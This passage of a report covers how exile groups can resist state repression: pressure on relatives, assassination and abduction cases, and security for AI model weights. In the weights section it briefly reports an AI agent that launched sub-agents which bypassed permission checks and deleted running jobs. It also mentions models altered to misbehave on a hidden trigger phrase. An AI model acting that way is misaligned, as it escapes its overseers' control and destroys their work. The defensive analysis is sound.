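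Three weeks after the video, financial investigators raided the Minsk office. Mikado told Reuters that the investigators were holding employees hostage and letting nobody out. Officers questioned more than 100 employees over two days, according to Belsat's *PandaDoc manager released*. Four stayed in custody: the office's director, its chief accountant, a product manager and a member of the personnel department. Investigators accused them of large-scale value added tax fraud. Mikado called the charges retaliation for the fund, and Belarusian human rights groups recognised all four as political prisoners.

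Mikado threatened to close the Belarusian company and publicise the case worldwide unless the authorities released the four detainees. Three of them left custody that October. Two of the three still faced charges and could not leave the country, according to *Two more PandaDoc prisoners walk free* by the Belarusian human rights group Viasna. The fourth, product manager Viktar Kuushynau, remained in detention until August 2021. The authorities dropped the case that month and said the accused had paid about $30,600 in compensation, according to Meduza's *Belarusian authorities drop fraud case against IT company PandaDoc* (2021).

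By then PandaDoc had decided to leave Belarus and move its employees out. It opened offices in Poland and Ukraine in 2021, according to Charter 97's *PandaDoc Finally Liquidated The Legal Entity In Belarus* (2022). Any employees who had moved to Ukraine faced the Russian invasion in February 2022.

Outsiders cannot tell whether the publicity, the payment or the company's departure ended the case. But Mikado made the offer while the staff were still in Minsk, and the company moved them only after the arrests. An offshore reserve that urged police and clerks to stop obeying would be making a very similar offer. Before making it, the reserve should find out which people at home the state would associate with it and give them time to leave.

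### Behdad Esfahbod

Esfahbod, an Iranian-Canadian engineer, wrote HarfBuzz, widely used software that displays scripts such as Persian. In January 2020, while working for Facebook in the United States, he flew to Iran for a two-week family visit. Intelligence officers of the Revolutionary Guards, a branch of Iran's military, already followed him on Instagram because of his activist friends. They learned from his photos that he was in the country, according to Journalism Is Not a Crime, a site that documents the persecution of journalists.

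Four agents stopped a Facebook employee in a Tehran street, took his phone, laptop and passport from his sister's flat, and drove him blindfolded to Evin Prison. Slate's *A Facebook Employee Was Tortured in Iran* (2021) describes a week of solitary confinement with six hours of interrogation a day. The agents copied his private data, threatened his family and spoke of ten years in prison. They wanted him to inform on people abroad who helped Iranians get around internet censorship, including staff of several organisations that The Washington Times (2020) names. They showed little interest in Facebook and left his work laptop alone. IranWire, a news site run by Iranian journalists abroad, reports that the Revolutionary Guards paid particular attention to software and filtering experts, so they may have been interested in his skills as well as his friendships.

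Esfahbod promised to cooperate and put up as bail a flat he owned, where his sister's family lived. He then left Iran and did not inform on anyone. In June 2020 the Guards phoned him, and he did not answer. They contacted his sister, and later a letter arrived at her home ordering him to report to prison. Esfahbod (2025) writes in *Behdad Esfahbod Iran Detention* that this letter made him decide to go public. That August he wrote that he had given up the flat as lost and did not know what the Guards would do to his friends and family (RFE/RL, 2020). His 2025 account mentions no later reprisals against them, though people with relatives in Iran have reason to be discreet. He also describes trauma, paranoia and a manic episode, and he left his job in summer 2020.

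Cases like this one reach the public because the person refused to inform. Someone who agreed and kept the agreement would have good reason to stay quiet, so Esfahbod's refusal is weak evidence of how most people respond.

### Choosing whom to threaten

A state that wants to pressure exiles through their families must first find out which exiles have family within reach. If an analyst needed two hours for each person on a list of 5,000 exiles, the work would take 10,000 hours, or more than five years for one person. In the deanonymisation experiment by Lermen and colleagues, an AI agent researched a person for $1 to $4. At that price, the whole list would cost between $5,000 and $20,000.

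The operator who tried to recruit informants in Syria had already used Claude to pick out people with relatives in Xinjiang. According to Anthropic, Iranian security units share a system called Arman, in which each person's file holds their national identity number, beliefs, criminal record and social media accounts, along with a tab marked "action". The units could presumably use the identity number to find official records of the person's parents and siblings.

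Somebody still has to visit the relative in person, but most authoritarian states have police in every town, and a visit takes an afternoon. The harder part was knowing which of thousands of families to visit, and AI has made that much easier. Anthropic does not report that anyone in Xinjiang received a visit because of the Syria operator's list, so the effect on families is a reasonable expectation that nobody has yet documented.

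### Weighing the responses

Exiles can break off contact on their own, and many do. This lets relatives tell the police truthfully that they know nothing. One Syrian interviewed by Moss and colleagues blocked his whole family on Facebook. But officials can still arrest relatives who have no contact with the exile, and the researchers found that cutting ties could not ensure a family's safety. The exile also loses the family, which may be what the state intended. Passing news through a relative in a third country is less cruel than silence, provided the go-between understands the risk. Another Syrian interviewee, a journalist, got weekly news of his parents' household through an aunt in Saudi Arabia.

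Publicity has had mixed results. The BBC first wrote privately to Iranian officials. When that failed, it complained to the United Nations in 2017, and the secretary-general expressed concern, but editors still felt they had few means of stopping the harassment. An Egyptian in Germany eased the pressure on his father by threatening to involve German politicians and journalists, but the pressure increased again after he appeared at public events. In the worst case in the study, Syria arrested a journalist's brother and a colleague to force him to return from Turkey, and two years later the families learned that both men had died in prison.

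Relatives bear most of the risk of publicity, so where possible they should decide whether to go public. The group should ask them long before any arrest, in person or on a call they can make safely. Activists whose families had given them permission to speak out felt less guilt. If the group can no longer ask a relative, it should consult a lawyer who knows the country and keep a statement ready in case the family wants it.

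Moving relatives out of the country is the only option that fully removes the state's hold over an exile, but it is slow, expensive and often impossible. Syria banned one dissident's mother, sisters and brothers from travelling as soon as he left, and China now requires the families of some AI specialists to get approval before going abroad. Relatives should therefore move before the exile becomes prominent, or before the state learns of the job. Elderly parents may lose a pension, a doctor and their friends, and some will refuse to go. Even a family that agrees will leave cousins behind. A group with little money should start with the relatives who depend most on the state, and budget for supporting them after they arrive.

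A duress signal is a phrase that tells the listener the speaker is not free to talk. There is little direct research evidence on these signals. The closest evidence comes from an Iranian editor who staged loud quarrels with his father on a tapped phone so that officers would think the father had no influence over him. The editor thought this helped "to some extent", but families who do it must keep up the act for as long as anyone might be listening.

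A good signal is something dull, such as asking after a neighbour who moved away years ago. The family should agree on it face to face and never write it down. An exile who hears it should stay calm, promise nothing, end the call naturally and note what was said. A second question, with an answer that appears nowhere online, can help expose someone using AI to imitate a relative. But people forget signals under stress, and if the police discover one, they may treat the relative as a conspirator.

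### Letting staff report an approach

An exile may hide such pressure for fear of losing a job and the work visa that depends on it. Facebook's treatment of Esfahbod shows how an employer can unintentionally make this worse. The company learned of his arrest within two days, and he believes it closed his Facebook accounts to keep intruders out, which was sensible. But after his release, its personnel department put him on unpaid leave and repeatedly asked when he would return. To recover the accounts, he would have had to go to Seattle. He told Slate that nobody asked what had happened in Iran. Meta, Facebook's parent company, said it takes precautions for high-risk countries but would not discuss his case.

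An exile group can promise that nobody will lose their post, pay or visa sponsorship for reporting an approach. The promise should also cover anything a member agreed to under threat, since Esfahbod could leave prison only by saying he would inform. One named person should take the report, ask what the officers wanted and whom they mentioned, and tell only those who need to know. The group may have to suspend the member's access to sensitive files for a while, and it should say so when it makes the promise, so that members do not see the suspension as a punishment.

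This costs money, because the group may be paying someone who cannot do their usual work. Colleagues may also grow suspicious of anyone whose access changes. A dishonest member could report a harmless approach to gain trust while concealing a serious one. These drawbacks are worth accepting, because without a report the group cannot help the family or warn the people the officers asked about.

### Whether to screen staff by nationality

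Some will argue that the group would not need these preparations if it refused to employ citizens of the origin state. This argument has some force, because a person with parents in Tehran is easier to threaten than one with parents in Toronto, whatever reporting rules the group adopts.

A group that exists to protect exiles cannot exclude them from its staff without giving up its purpose. It would also lose the people who speak the language, recognise a false name and know which threats are serious. Any exiles who stayed on staff would have a reason to hide a call from home. Selecting staff by national origin may also be illegal in many host countries.

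Nationality is a poor measure of the danger because, like the country of a first degree, it does not show where a person's relatives live now. It also misses people who are recruited for money. The operator who targeted Uyghurs in Syria offered to pay informants there, and a ban on Chinese citizens would not have excluded a Syrian who accepted.

The group can instead ask every applicant the threat assessment's questions about family and property, and add one about debt. It can use the answers to decide what support each person needs and which files they should not be able to open alone.

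## Guarding against abduction, assault and assassination

When threats against an exile's family fail, a state may try to seize, injure or kill the exile. Few exiles face this, and the precautions against it can take over a person's life. A group should know how common such attacks are and how the attackers reached their targets before it decides who needs these precautions.

### How common killings and abductions are

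Freedom House's *Tracking Physical Transnational Repression* (2022) categorizes the 735 incidents it recorded between 2014 and 2021. The closest category to abduction is rendition, which means taking someone back to the origin state with little or no legal process.

| Tactic | Share of incidents | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Detention | 42% | 309 |
| Rendition | 26% | 191 |
| Unlawful deportation | 22% | 162 |
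| Assassination | 4% | 32 |
| Everything else, including assault | 6% | 40 |

The 32 assassinations, about four a year worldwide, are the only exact count, and the other numbers are calculated from rounded percentages. The 32 probably includes failed attempts, because Schenkkan and Linzer included them in their earlier tally of 26.

Later figures show much the same pattern. Detentions and unlawful deportations made up 744 of the 1,219 incidents Freedom House had recorded by the end of 2024. In 2025, killings, assaults and abductions together accounted for at most 29 of the 126 incidents.

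The regional totals cover all tactics, so they are a poor guide to where killings happen. Outside the regions with the most incidents, Gorokhovskaia and Vaughan count 21 incidents in the Middle East and North Africa in 2025 and eight in Eurasia. They also describe the murder of a former Cambodian legislator in Thailand in January 2025. Latin America had few incidents, but some were very violent. In October 2025, gunmen in Bogotá shot two exiled Venezuelan activists, who survived with 14 bullet wounds between them, according to CIVICUS Lens.

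An assessor can learn more from the origin state's own record than from any average. Russia was responsible for a third of the assassinations up to 2021, and assassinations made up a quarter of its recorded incidents. An exile from Russia has more reason to guard against assassination than an exile from a state that relies mostly on deportations.

### Ruhollah Zam and the false interview

Ruhollah Zam ran Amad News, a channel on the messaging app Telegram that encouraged Iranians to join the protests of 2017 and 2018. It had up to two million followers. Zam lived in France as a refugee under French police protection. By 2019 Telegram had suspended the channel for inciting violence, and he feared he was losing influence, according to The Times of Israel's *How Iran lured a dissident from France to his execution* (2021).

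A man claiming to be an Iranian businessman then suggested a new television channel. Its first broadcast would be an interview with Ayatollah Ali Sistani, one of the most influential clerics in Shia Islam, and Zam would have to go to Iraq for it. His lawyer shouted that he would never come back. His bodyguard also advised against the trip, but Zam said he was tired of waiting and flew to Baghdad through Jordan. Iran's Revolutionary Guards arrested him there on 14 October 2019, according to Iranian state-run media cited by the Committee to Protect Journalists (CPJ, 2020). Iran hanged him in December 2020.

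There is no public evidence that anyone tracked Zam's phone. The planners seem to have understood his ambitions, but they could have learned about them from his posts, a former friend or a hacked device. IranWire reported an unproven claim by a former Iranian security official that French intelligence had helped, in the hope of freeing a captured French officer.

Zam was protected well enough in France that Iran had to lure him out of the country. Khashoggi also went to the place where his killers were waiting. Protecting an exile's home is therefore of limited use unless someone also checks invitations to go elsewhere.

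### Roman Protasevich and the forced landing

On 23 May 2021 Roman Protasevich boarded a Ryanair flight from Athens to Vilnius, where he lived. He had edited Nexta, a Telegram channel that helped coordinate the 2020 protests in Belarus. As the plane crossed Belarus, air traffic control told the pilots there was a bomb on board and recommended landing in Minsk. Police there arrested him and his partner, Sofia Sapega.

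ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, investigated and heard two incompatible accounts of how Belarus had found the journalist Roman Protasevich (*Event Involving Ryanair Flight FR4978 in Belarus Airspace on 23 May 2021*, 2022). Belarusian officials said they learned he was on board when his phone connected to a local network, eight minutes before landing. But the air traffic controller said that a man he took for a state security officer had entered the control room about half an hour before the plane left Athens. A supervisor then told the controller that the flight had a bomb on board and should land in Minsk.

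The email records support the controller. The sender's email account shows a bomb threat sent to Minsk airport about 26 minutes after the controller had warned the pilots. Belarus says it had received an earlier copy, but the account has no record of one. ICAO's governing council concluded that the threat was deliberately false and that senior Belarusian officials had ordered staff to pass it on.

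The phone connection probably only confirmed what Belarus already knew. VICE's *Belarusian or Russian Agents ‘Stalked’ Roman Protasevich During His Holiday in Greece* cites unnamed Greek officials who said people with Russian passports had followed Protasevich around Greece. They believed the surveillance had begun when he arrived for a conference two weeks earlier. Hacked messages or airline bookings could also have revealed his flight, but nobody has shown that they did.

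Protasevich noticed people following him at the airport and told colleagues, but he still boarded. A Belarusian court sentenced him to eight years in prison in 2023, and the president pardoned him within three weeks. Belarus now says he was its agent all along. *What happened to jailed Belarus dissident Raman Pratasevich?* (Bernstein, 2026) says nobody can verify this claim.

In another case, phone data helped to reconstruct the abduction of Jamshid Sharmahd, an Iranian-German dissident living in the United States who disappeared while travelling in July 2020. His phone moved from Dubai into Oman and stopped transmitting in the port of Sohar, according to ABC News' *Iranian-German prisoner Jamshid Sharmahd, who lived in US, executed in Iran*. Iran announced his capture two days later. Sharing a live location with one trusted person carries some risk, but on a dangerous trip it may provide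 the only evidence of where the traveller went.

### Roberto Samcam and the known address

A gunman killed Roberto Samcam at his home near San José, Costa Rica, on 19 June 2025. Samcam, a retired Nicaraguan army major and outspoken critic of the country's ruler, Daniel Ortega, had lived in Costa Rica since 2018. *The First Level of Justice* (Chamorro, 2026) reports that he had returned from a long stay in California four days before the murder, and that two of the suspects had attended an event in San José the day before it.

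The attack on Roberto Samcam was simple. The gunman and two accomplices watched the apartment complex for about an hour, according to Confidencial's *The Killing of Roberto Samcam in Costa Rica*. The gunman then walked in, went up to the second floor and shot him. The head of Costa Rica's investigative police called the attack crude and said the killers had left many traces.

Prosecutors charged five Costa Ricans in June 2026 over the murder of Roberto Samcam. Investigators say a Nicaraguan prisoner in a Costa Rican jail handled more than $16,000 and used it to hire the killers, though the indictment does not name him. The police call the motive "ideological" and link it to Samcam's help with a UN report on the Nicaraguan army's role in repression, according to Confidencial's *Costa Rica’s OIJ Classifies the Murder of Roberto Samcam as “Ideological”*. Nobody has yet proved who ordered the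 murder.

The lawyer for Samcam's family inferred from the timing that the killers knew he was back. They might have learned it from a social media post or an informant, or by watching the building. Investigators have not publicly described any digital tracking of Samcam, although they identified the suspects with the help of camera footage and phones.

Knowing a target's address also makes abduction easier. In February 2024, men in fake police uniforms took Ronald Ojeda, a former Venezuelan army lieutenant, from his flat in Santiago, Chile. His body was found nine days later. Chilean prosecutors concluded that Venezuela's government had ordered the killing and that a Venezuelan gang had carried it out.

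### The hired men who looked for Masih Alinejad

Iran has repeatedly tried to kidnap or kill Masih Alinejad, an Iranian-American journalist in New York. After plans to kidnap her failed in 2020 and 2021, the Revolutionary Guards offered a senior member of an Azerbaijani faction of the Russian mob $500,000 to have her killed. The Guards supplied her home address, according to *Two Russian Mob Leaders Sentenced To 25 Years In Prison For Murder-For-Hire*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York.

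In July 2022 a gang member, Khalid Mehdiyev, bought an assault rifle with money from the advance and watched her home for several days. On 28 July, police stopped his car after a traffic violation and found the loaded rifle. Mehdiyev had reported that he was ready, so the stop may have saved her life. A court sentenced two of the organisers in October 2025.

The next attempt, in 2024, was cheaper and slower. An Iranian agent offered $100,000 to Carlisle Rivera, whom he had met in prison. Rivera and a friend scouted a university where Alinejad was due to speak and repeatedly watched a house where they believed she lived. They searched for months without success, and Rivera complained that she was "hard to catch", according to the same office's *Brooklyn Man Sentenced To 15 Years In Prison For Murder-For-Hire Plot*. The FBI's task force stopped him before he could find her.

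Published accounts do not explain how Iran obtained her address, which could have come from a data broker, a hacked account or someone who followed her home. Rivera knew one place and date to find her from the announcement of her talk, without any hacking. The complaint against him is some of the best evidence that being hard to find protects a target, because each extra week he spent searching gave the police more time to catch him.

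### The plot that French police stopped

In October 2025, French police moved the exiled Russian activist Vladimir Osechkin between safe houses. Osechkin lives in Biarritz, and his group, Gulagu.net, publishes evidence of torture in Russian prisons. He has reported threats to his life since 2022 (Blackburn, 2025, *French police arrest four in alleged plot targeting exiled Russian activist*).

French prosecutors opened an investigation in September into a plan to kill, injure or abduct a Russian dissident. Police arrested four men on 13 October, and prosecutors charged them with forming a terrorist association, according to The Standard's *France charges four over plot against Russia dissident*. Prosecutors did not name the intended victim or say whether a foreign state was involved.

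Osechkin says the men looked for escape routes and filmed the place where he regularly livestreamed, according to Arab News' *French police arrest 4 in alleged plot targeting exiled Russian activist*. The Russian outlet The New Times (2025) cites a French newspaper report that investigators found surveillance videos on one suspect's phone. The suspects could have recognised the location from his broadcasts, but the public accounts don't include how they found it.

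This case is the best example of protection working, because the police acted on intelligence about the plot and moved the target while they gathered evidence. An exile group cannot by itself act on such intelligence, but it can make moving a threatened member easier by agreeing in advance where they would go.

### The Iranian scientists and their guards' phones

Israel killed more than a dozen Iranian nuclear scientists during its war with Iran in June 2025. Their government considered them valuable and guarded them, so their deaths show what an advanced intelligence service can do to protected specialists. They were not exiles, though, and most exiles will never be attacked by an air force.

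That August, The New York Times reported, citing Israeli and Iranian officials, that carelessness by guards and drivers over several years had played a central part in helping Israel locate Iranian scientists and commanders. Senior Iranians often left their phones behind because they knew Israel could track them, but their guards and drivers carried phones, and some guards posted on social media. In one attack, Israel found a secret meeting in a bunker by tracking the phones of guards who had come with the leaders.

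Both governments had reasons to tell this story. Israel gains if Iranian officials distrust their guards, and Iran may prefer blaming careless guards to admitting to informants at a higher level. The method is still plausible, since guards carry their phones wherever the protected person goes.

### Precautions, in the order to take them

A group should begin by keeping its members' home addresses secret, which is cheap and makes every later precaution more effective. Members can have post sent to an office or a rented mailbox and leave their names off the doorbell. They should never livestream from home or from the same place every week. A leaked address stays dangerous for as long as the person lives there, so a highly threatened member may have to move.

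When planning travel, the group already needs to check extradition treaties and transit countries. Protasevich's case shows that it should also check which countries the plane will fly over. The EU has stopped its airlines from crossing Belarus, but other airlines and other countries may still pose a risk. Members should keep their return dates private. They should also agree that anyone who notices surveillance at an airport will not board, and will instead stay on the public side or find the local police.

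Zam's friends could only advise him. A group can ask its members to agree in advance that two named colleagues may veto a trip. The agreement has no legal force, but it obliges the traveller to explain the offer to people who are less excited about it. The veto should cover the group's leader, who will probably receive the most flattering invitations.

A stranger who proposes a meeting should not also choose the place and the transport. The Mossad's caller chose both when he took Krug, who managed the missile engineers in Munich, to a villa. A member can insist on meeting at a lawyer's office in the host country and bring a colleague. Calling the supposed host can expose a false invitation, but even a genuine interview in Baghdad would have put Zam within Iran's reach.

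Alarms help only if someone can arrive in time. Samcam's killer walked from the entrance to his door, so a locked lobby and a strong front door might have protected him better than a panic button. Strong doors and alarms work best together, because the door gives help time to arrive. Members should also not open the door to unexpected police until they have called the station, since a uniform is easy to fake.

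The attackers' surveillance offers an earlier warning. Men watched the homes or workplaces of Samcam, Alinejad and Osechkin for anything from an hour to several months before acting. A household can record unfamiliar cars that return, with their number plates, and tell the police. This costs nothing, but people who live like this for years may become exhausted or start to see danger everywhere. A camera can do some of the watching, provided that it has a strong password and doesn't show the family's movements to anyone who hacks it.

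If a threat becomes specific, the member should move at once and let others investigate afterwards. The temporary home should have no link to the group, and the family should leave their usual phones and car behind. Organisations can also move. Freedom House reports that Iran International, a Persian-language broadcaster in London, moved to Washington in February 2023 after serious threats to its staff and later returned with help from British police. Moving disrupts work and children's schooling, so a family that has to move every few months may be better off settling in another city.

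Guards come last because they cost the most and cannot make up for a reckless trip. They are worth having when a threat of violence is credible and the person cannot stay out of public view, for example during a trial or a speaking tour.

### What guards cost and who pays

Few figures have been published on the cost of guarding exiles. Meta reported in its 2024 statement to shareholders that it spent more than $20 million the previous year protecting its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, but that is close to the most anyone spends. A rough calculation is more useful to a small group. Keeping one guard on duty for all 8,760 hours of a year takes about five full-time employees and, at an assumed €40 an hour, would cost about €350,000. Two guards would cost about €700,000, before cars and travel. With €350,000, the group could instead rent a spare flat at €1,500 a month for 19 years.

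States pay for the protection of the few people they decide to protect, as France did for Osechkin. Other exiles usually pay for their own protection or rely on an employer or charity, and charitable money has become scarcer. CIVICUS Lens reports that cuts to American aid took away funds that had helped threatened activists relocate. Lifeline, an emergency fund backed by several donors, closed in 2025.

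If a state protects an exile because of valuable AI files, the group should ask how long that protection would last once the files lost their value.

Guards can also expose the exile they protect. Their employer keeps rosters and invoices with the client's address, and a shift change at the same hour every day shows neighbours which building is guarded. Guards and drivers know the exile's routines and could sell them. The group should hire few people, vary the shifts, use a codename on paperwork and forbid staff from posting about their work online. Guards can leave their own phones at a base and carry phones that the group supplies. But a phone that travels only with the exile can also be used to track them, so the group should replace these phones from time to time. Guards still need a way to call for help, since most exiles are more likely to be harmed by a slow ambulance than by a state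 that can track the guards' phones.

### Whether AI has changed physical attacks

The Associated Press reported in June 2025 that Israeli intelligence had used AI to sift data and help choose targets before the attack on Iran. There is no comparable evidence that AI has been used in an attack on an exile. In the cases described here, people posed as businessmen, followed a traveller or sat outside a house, and none of the published accounts mentions AI.

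AI could still make several parts of this work cheaper. A model can study a target's ambitions and write the messages for a lure like the one that caught Zam, and the operators Anthropic caught were already using one to look for venues. But somebody still has to hire the attackers, and the attackers still get arrested. Suppose that finding and studying a target takes an analyst 100 hours at $50 an hour, and that AI removes this $5,000 cost. If the killers are paid $100,000, the plot would become about 5 per cent cheaper. If they are paid $16,000, it would become about 24 per cent cheaper, so the saving matters most for crude attacks on people with little protection.

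AI's larger effect may be to help attackers find their targets faster. Rivera searched for months, and a better lead could have brought him to the right address before the police reached him. Keeping addresses secret and movements unpredictable therefore becomes more valuable as AI improves, even if the number of plots stays the same.

Yearly totals are unlikely to reveal a change soon. If the true rate stayed at four assassinations a year and each was independent of the others, about one year in nine would still have seven or more by chance. The clearest evidence would be an AI-written profile, found on a phone or computer seized after an arrest, containing details that the attackers then used. A run of attacks on exiles with no public profile and no known address would also be suggestive, as would cases in which hired men found an exile's new home within days of a secret move. Investigators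 would first have to rule out an informant, since using one is still the simplest way to find someone.

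## Protecting model weights from theft, destruction and coerced staff

Even if an exile group keeps its specialists safe, a state that wants to deprive it of its model might copy the weights, destroy them, alter them or stop anyone from running them. The group should decide which of these it fears most before it spends money, because some measures that prevent one make another easier.

### What a state might do to the weights

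| Aim | What the group has left | Main defence |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the file | A working model | Few people with access, slow connections to the outside |
| Destroy it | Nothing, unless there is a spare copy | Copies in several places |
| Alter it | A model that seems sound but fails or misleads | Regular checks against a trusted record |
| Stop it running | A file nobody can use | Spare chips, money and operators |

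An AI company fears copying most, because it sells access to a model its rivals lack. An offshore reserve exists to keep some AI out of the rulers' control, so it loses more from destruction than from copying. If the rulers copy its weights, it still has its model and they may gain little they did not already have, but it has failed if they destroy the only copy. Tampering could be worse than destruction, since the group might go on trusting a model that someone has trained to give bad advice whenever a certain phrase appears.

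Copying can still do harm. The rulers could test the stolen model in private until they found questions that mislead it. They could also extract any information about the group's members that the group had trained into it. Criminals who obtained a copy could use it against strangers, and the host state might then shut the reserve down.

Spare copies protect against destruction but give thieves more places to try. As an invented example, suppose that each year every storage site has a 10 per cent chance that its copy will be destroyed and a 5 per cent chance that it will be stolen, independently of the other sites.

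| Copies | Chance of losing every copy | Chance that a thief gets one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 5% |
| 2 | 1% | 9.8% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 14.3% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 18.5% |

For a reserve, the third copy is probably worth the added risk of theft. But the sites are independent only if no single person has access to them all and no single password opens them all. Otherwise, one administrator could delete all three copies from a laptop.

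Encryption lets the group store several copies of the weights, which protects against destruction, without adding much risk of theft, because an encrypted copy is useless without its key. The group can then concentrate on guarding the key. A method called secret sharing splits the key among, say, five people so that any three can rebuild it and any two learn nothing about it. If each holder independently has a 10 per cent chance of being unreachable when needed, the chance that fewer than three remain is about 0.9 per cent. If each independently has a 10 per cent chance of giving up their share under pressure, the chance that a state collects three is also about 0.9 per cent. If one person held the whole key, both risks would be 10 per cent.

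A state can pressure several holders at once by threatening their relatives, so no more than two of the five should have close family within its reach. The running copy needs separate protection because a computer has to decrypt the weights to use them.

### Noticing that someone has changed the model

To detect tampering, a group can record a fingerprint of the weights, the same kind of short code that shows whether a downloaded program is genuine. The key holders keep it on paper, and the operator recalculates it each time the model starts. The check won't detect changes made to the weights before the group took the fingerprint, or changes to the software that runs the model.

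Anthropic's *Previous goals*, an archive of its safety plans, warns that very sophisticated attackers may try to modify the company's models after training, to sabotage its work or use the models for their own purposes. By October 2026 the company had built a prototype that checks whether the answers its customers receive come from a particular set of weights. While building it, the company began signing all text passed between its internal systems, which exposed one rare, harmless fault.

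A small group can get some of the same benefit by running two copies at separate sites and comparing their answers to a few hundred fixed questions. This would reveal clumsy damage but not a hidden trigger phrase, which nobody would think to include in the test.

### RAND's five security levels

Most discussion of weight security uses vocabulary from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND. The report draws on interviews with more than 30 experts and lists 38 routes to a model's weights, in nine groups. Some are familiar, such as unpatched software, stolen passwords and compromised suppliers. Others include eavesdropping on a computer's electrical emissions, bribery, extortion, planting a job applicant, armed break-ins and military takeover. Attackers have used the vast majority of these routes against real targets. RAND stresses that strong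 defences against one group of attacks do not make up for weak ones against another.

The report then defines five levels by the attacker each should stop:

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Examples of what it demands |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access controls, multi-factor logins |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate effort | Hardware security keys, guarded data centres |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Very restricted access, two independent layers of security |
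| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Output limits built into hardware, four layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, eight layers |

At SL5, an organisation keeps its weights on a network with no outside connection, except for the copies that serve customers. Its rules on moving data are so strict that even approved staff could not take much out of the room. It uses only hardware and software that it made itself or got from an extremely reliable supplier. It also provides personal protection for executives and anyone who handles sensitive material. In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 was not yet possible and expected that reaching it would take help from national security agencies.

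The experts disagreed most about the top security levels. Some thought SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. SL4 and SL5 are therefore informed guesses about what would work.

RAND considered only theft, so a reserve that followed all of its advice could keep its weights secret and still lose them in a fire. RAND also assumed that a leading model must stay online for customers, and an online model is one of the hardest things to secure. A reserve can keep its spare copies offline in a safe, where nobody can attack them over a network.

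### How close the laboratories had come by late 2026

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed follow-up. It is a first draft, written for a non-profit task force that includes security staff from leading AI companies. The draft assumes an attacker equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. Unlike RAND's report, it covers tampering and loss of access as well as theft.

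Its central idea is the "weight enclave", an isolated group of machines in one building that holds the decrypted weights. Hardware limits how fast data can leave, and larger transfers have to travel on an encrypted drive. People can enter unescorted only with the highest clearance, and must work in pairs. The task force wants companies to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to reach this standard within six months of deciding to do so.

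Thiergart and colleagues list several problems they have not solved. Private companies may be unable to vet staff well enough without government help. Nobody can reliably detect poisoned training data. Commercial AI chips lack some of the protection the standard requires, and their makers do not promise that the chips will withstand physical attacks.

Companies remain well short of this. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay, puts the leading ones at roughly SL3. In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that its protections did not cover state programmes aimed specifically at the company, or insiders with continuing access to systems that process weights. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, a security blogger's 2026 account of the company's document, Anthropic said that August that no leading AI developer could stop such programmes.

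In May Anthropic doubted that isolated networks would be practical within one or two years. By October it had built a small isolated prototype, without matching physical security, to measure how much isolation would slow its staff. It also planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. IFP's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a US national effort to reach that level.

If companies worth hundreds of billions of dollars don't expect to keep out a determined state, a group of exiles shouldn't either. The group should make theft slow and risky, and set up the reserve so that it survives a successful theft.

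### What has leaked so far

RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the best models of its time leaked permanently. The cases were a Meta language model in March 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in January 2024. Both leaks came from copies the companies had given to outsiders, not from break-ins at their data centres. Meta had shared its weights with approved researchers, and Mistral blamed an employee of a customer with early access.

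No state appears to have been publicly caught stealing the weights of a leading model. This is little reassurance, because national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the most advanced state attacks that they knew of had never become public.

Outsiders have used a leading model without authorisation and without taking its weights. In April 2026, Anthropic learned from an outside tip that contractors at companies that label its data had exploited a flaw to obtain an access key. They had access to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, for about two weeks, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic cut them off within 90 minutes of finding out, which it could not have done if they had copied the weights.

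Data can also be lost without an attack. The blogger's account of *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes an employee who gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computer cluster. The agent started other agents that skipped the usual permission checks, and one of them deleted many running jobs. Anthropic found out only because the jobs had disappeared. At least one backup of the weights should therefore be stored where no AI agent or single employee can delete it.

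### How long it takes to move a large model

A model's file size is roughly its number of weights multiplied by the space each one takes. A model with one trillion weights at two bytes each fills two terabytes. The time to send it is:

time in seconds = 8 × size in bytes ÷ speed in bits per second

A thief can shrink the file first by storing each weight less precisely. The table assumes compression to a quarter of the original size, which usually reduces a model's quality somewhat.

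| Speed of the outgoing connection | Full file (2 TB) | Compressed file (0.5 TB) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits a second | 27 minutes | 7 minutes |
| 1 gigabit a second | 4.4 hours | 1.1 hours |
| 100 megabits a second | 1.9 days | 11 hours |
| 1 megabit a second | 185 days | 46 days |
| 100 kilobits a second | 5.1 years | 1.3 years |

A thief could take the whole model overnight on an ordinary office connection. If the connection were limited to 100 kilobits a second, the theft would take more than a year even with compression, and somebody would notice the thief using all of the bandwidth. A thief who used only a tenth of it to stay hidden would need almost 13 years.

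A small group can operate under a bandwidth limit that would be far too low for a company with millions of customers. Plain English text takes about six bytes a word, so 100 kilobits a second carries about 2,000 words a second, enough for 50 people to each receive 40 words a second.

Security experts interviewed by RAND disagreed about how much output limits help. Some called them extremely useful, while others thought them ineffective and harmful to normal work. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) warns that compression makes it easier to smuggle weights out over a network. The group should therefore base its limit on the size of the smallest version of the model a thief would find useful.

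A limit on network speed also doesn't stop someone from copying the weights to a pocket-sized drive, which can hold two terabytes, so the group has to block the machine's ports and watch who opens its case. The limit also slows the owners' own transfers. If the building came under threat, they could not send the weights to safety in time, so a spare copy has to be stored elsewhere beforehand.

### The Twitter employees

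People with legitimate access can get around most of these barriers. In two cases at American technology companies, states used such people against exiles, though neither case involved model weights.

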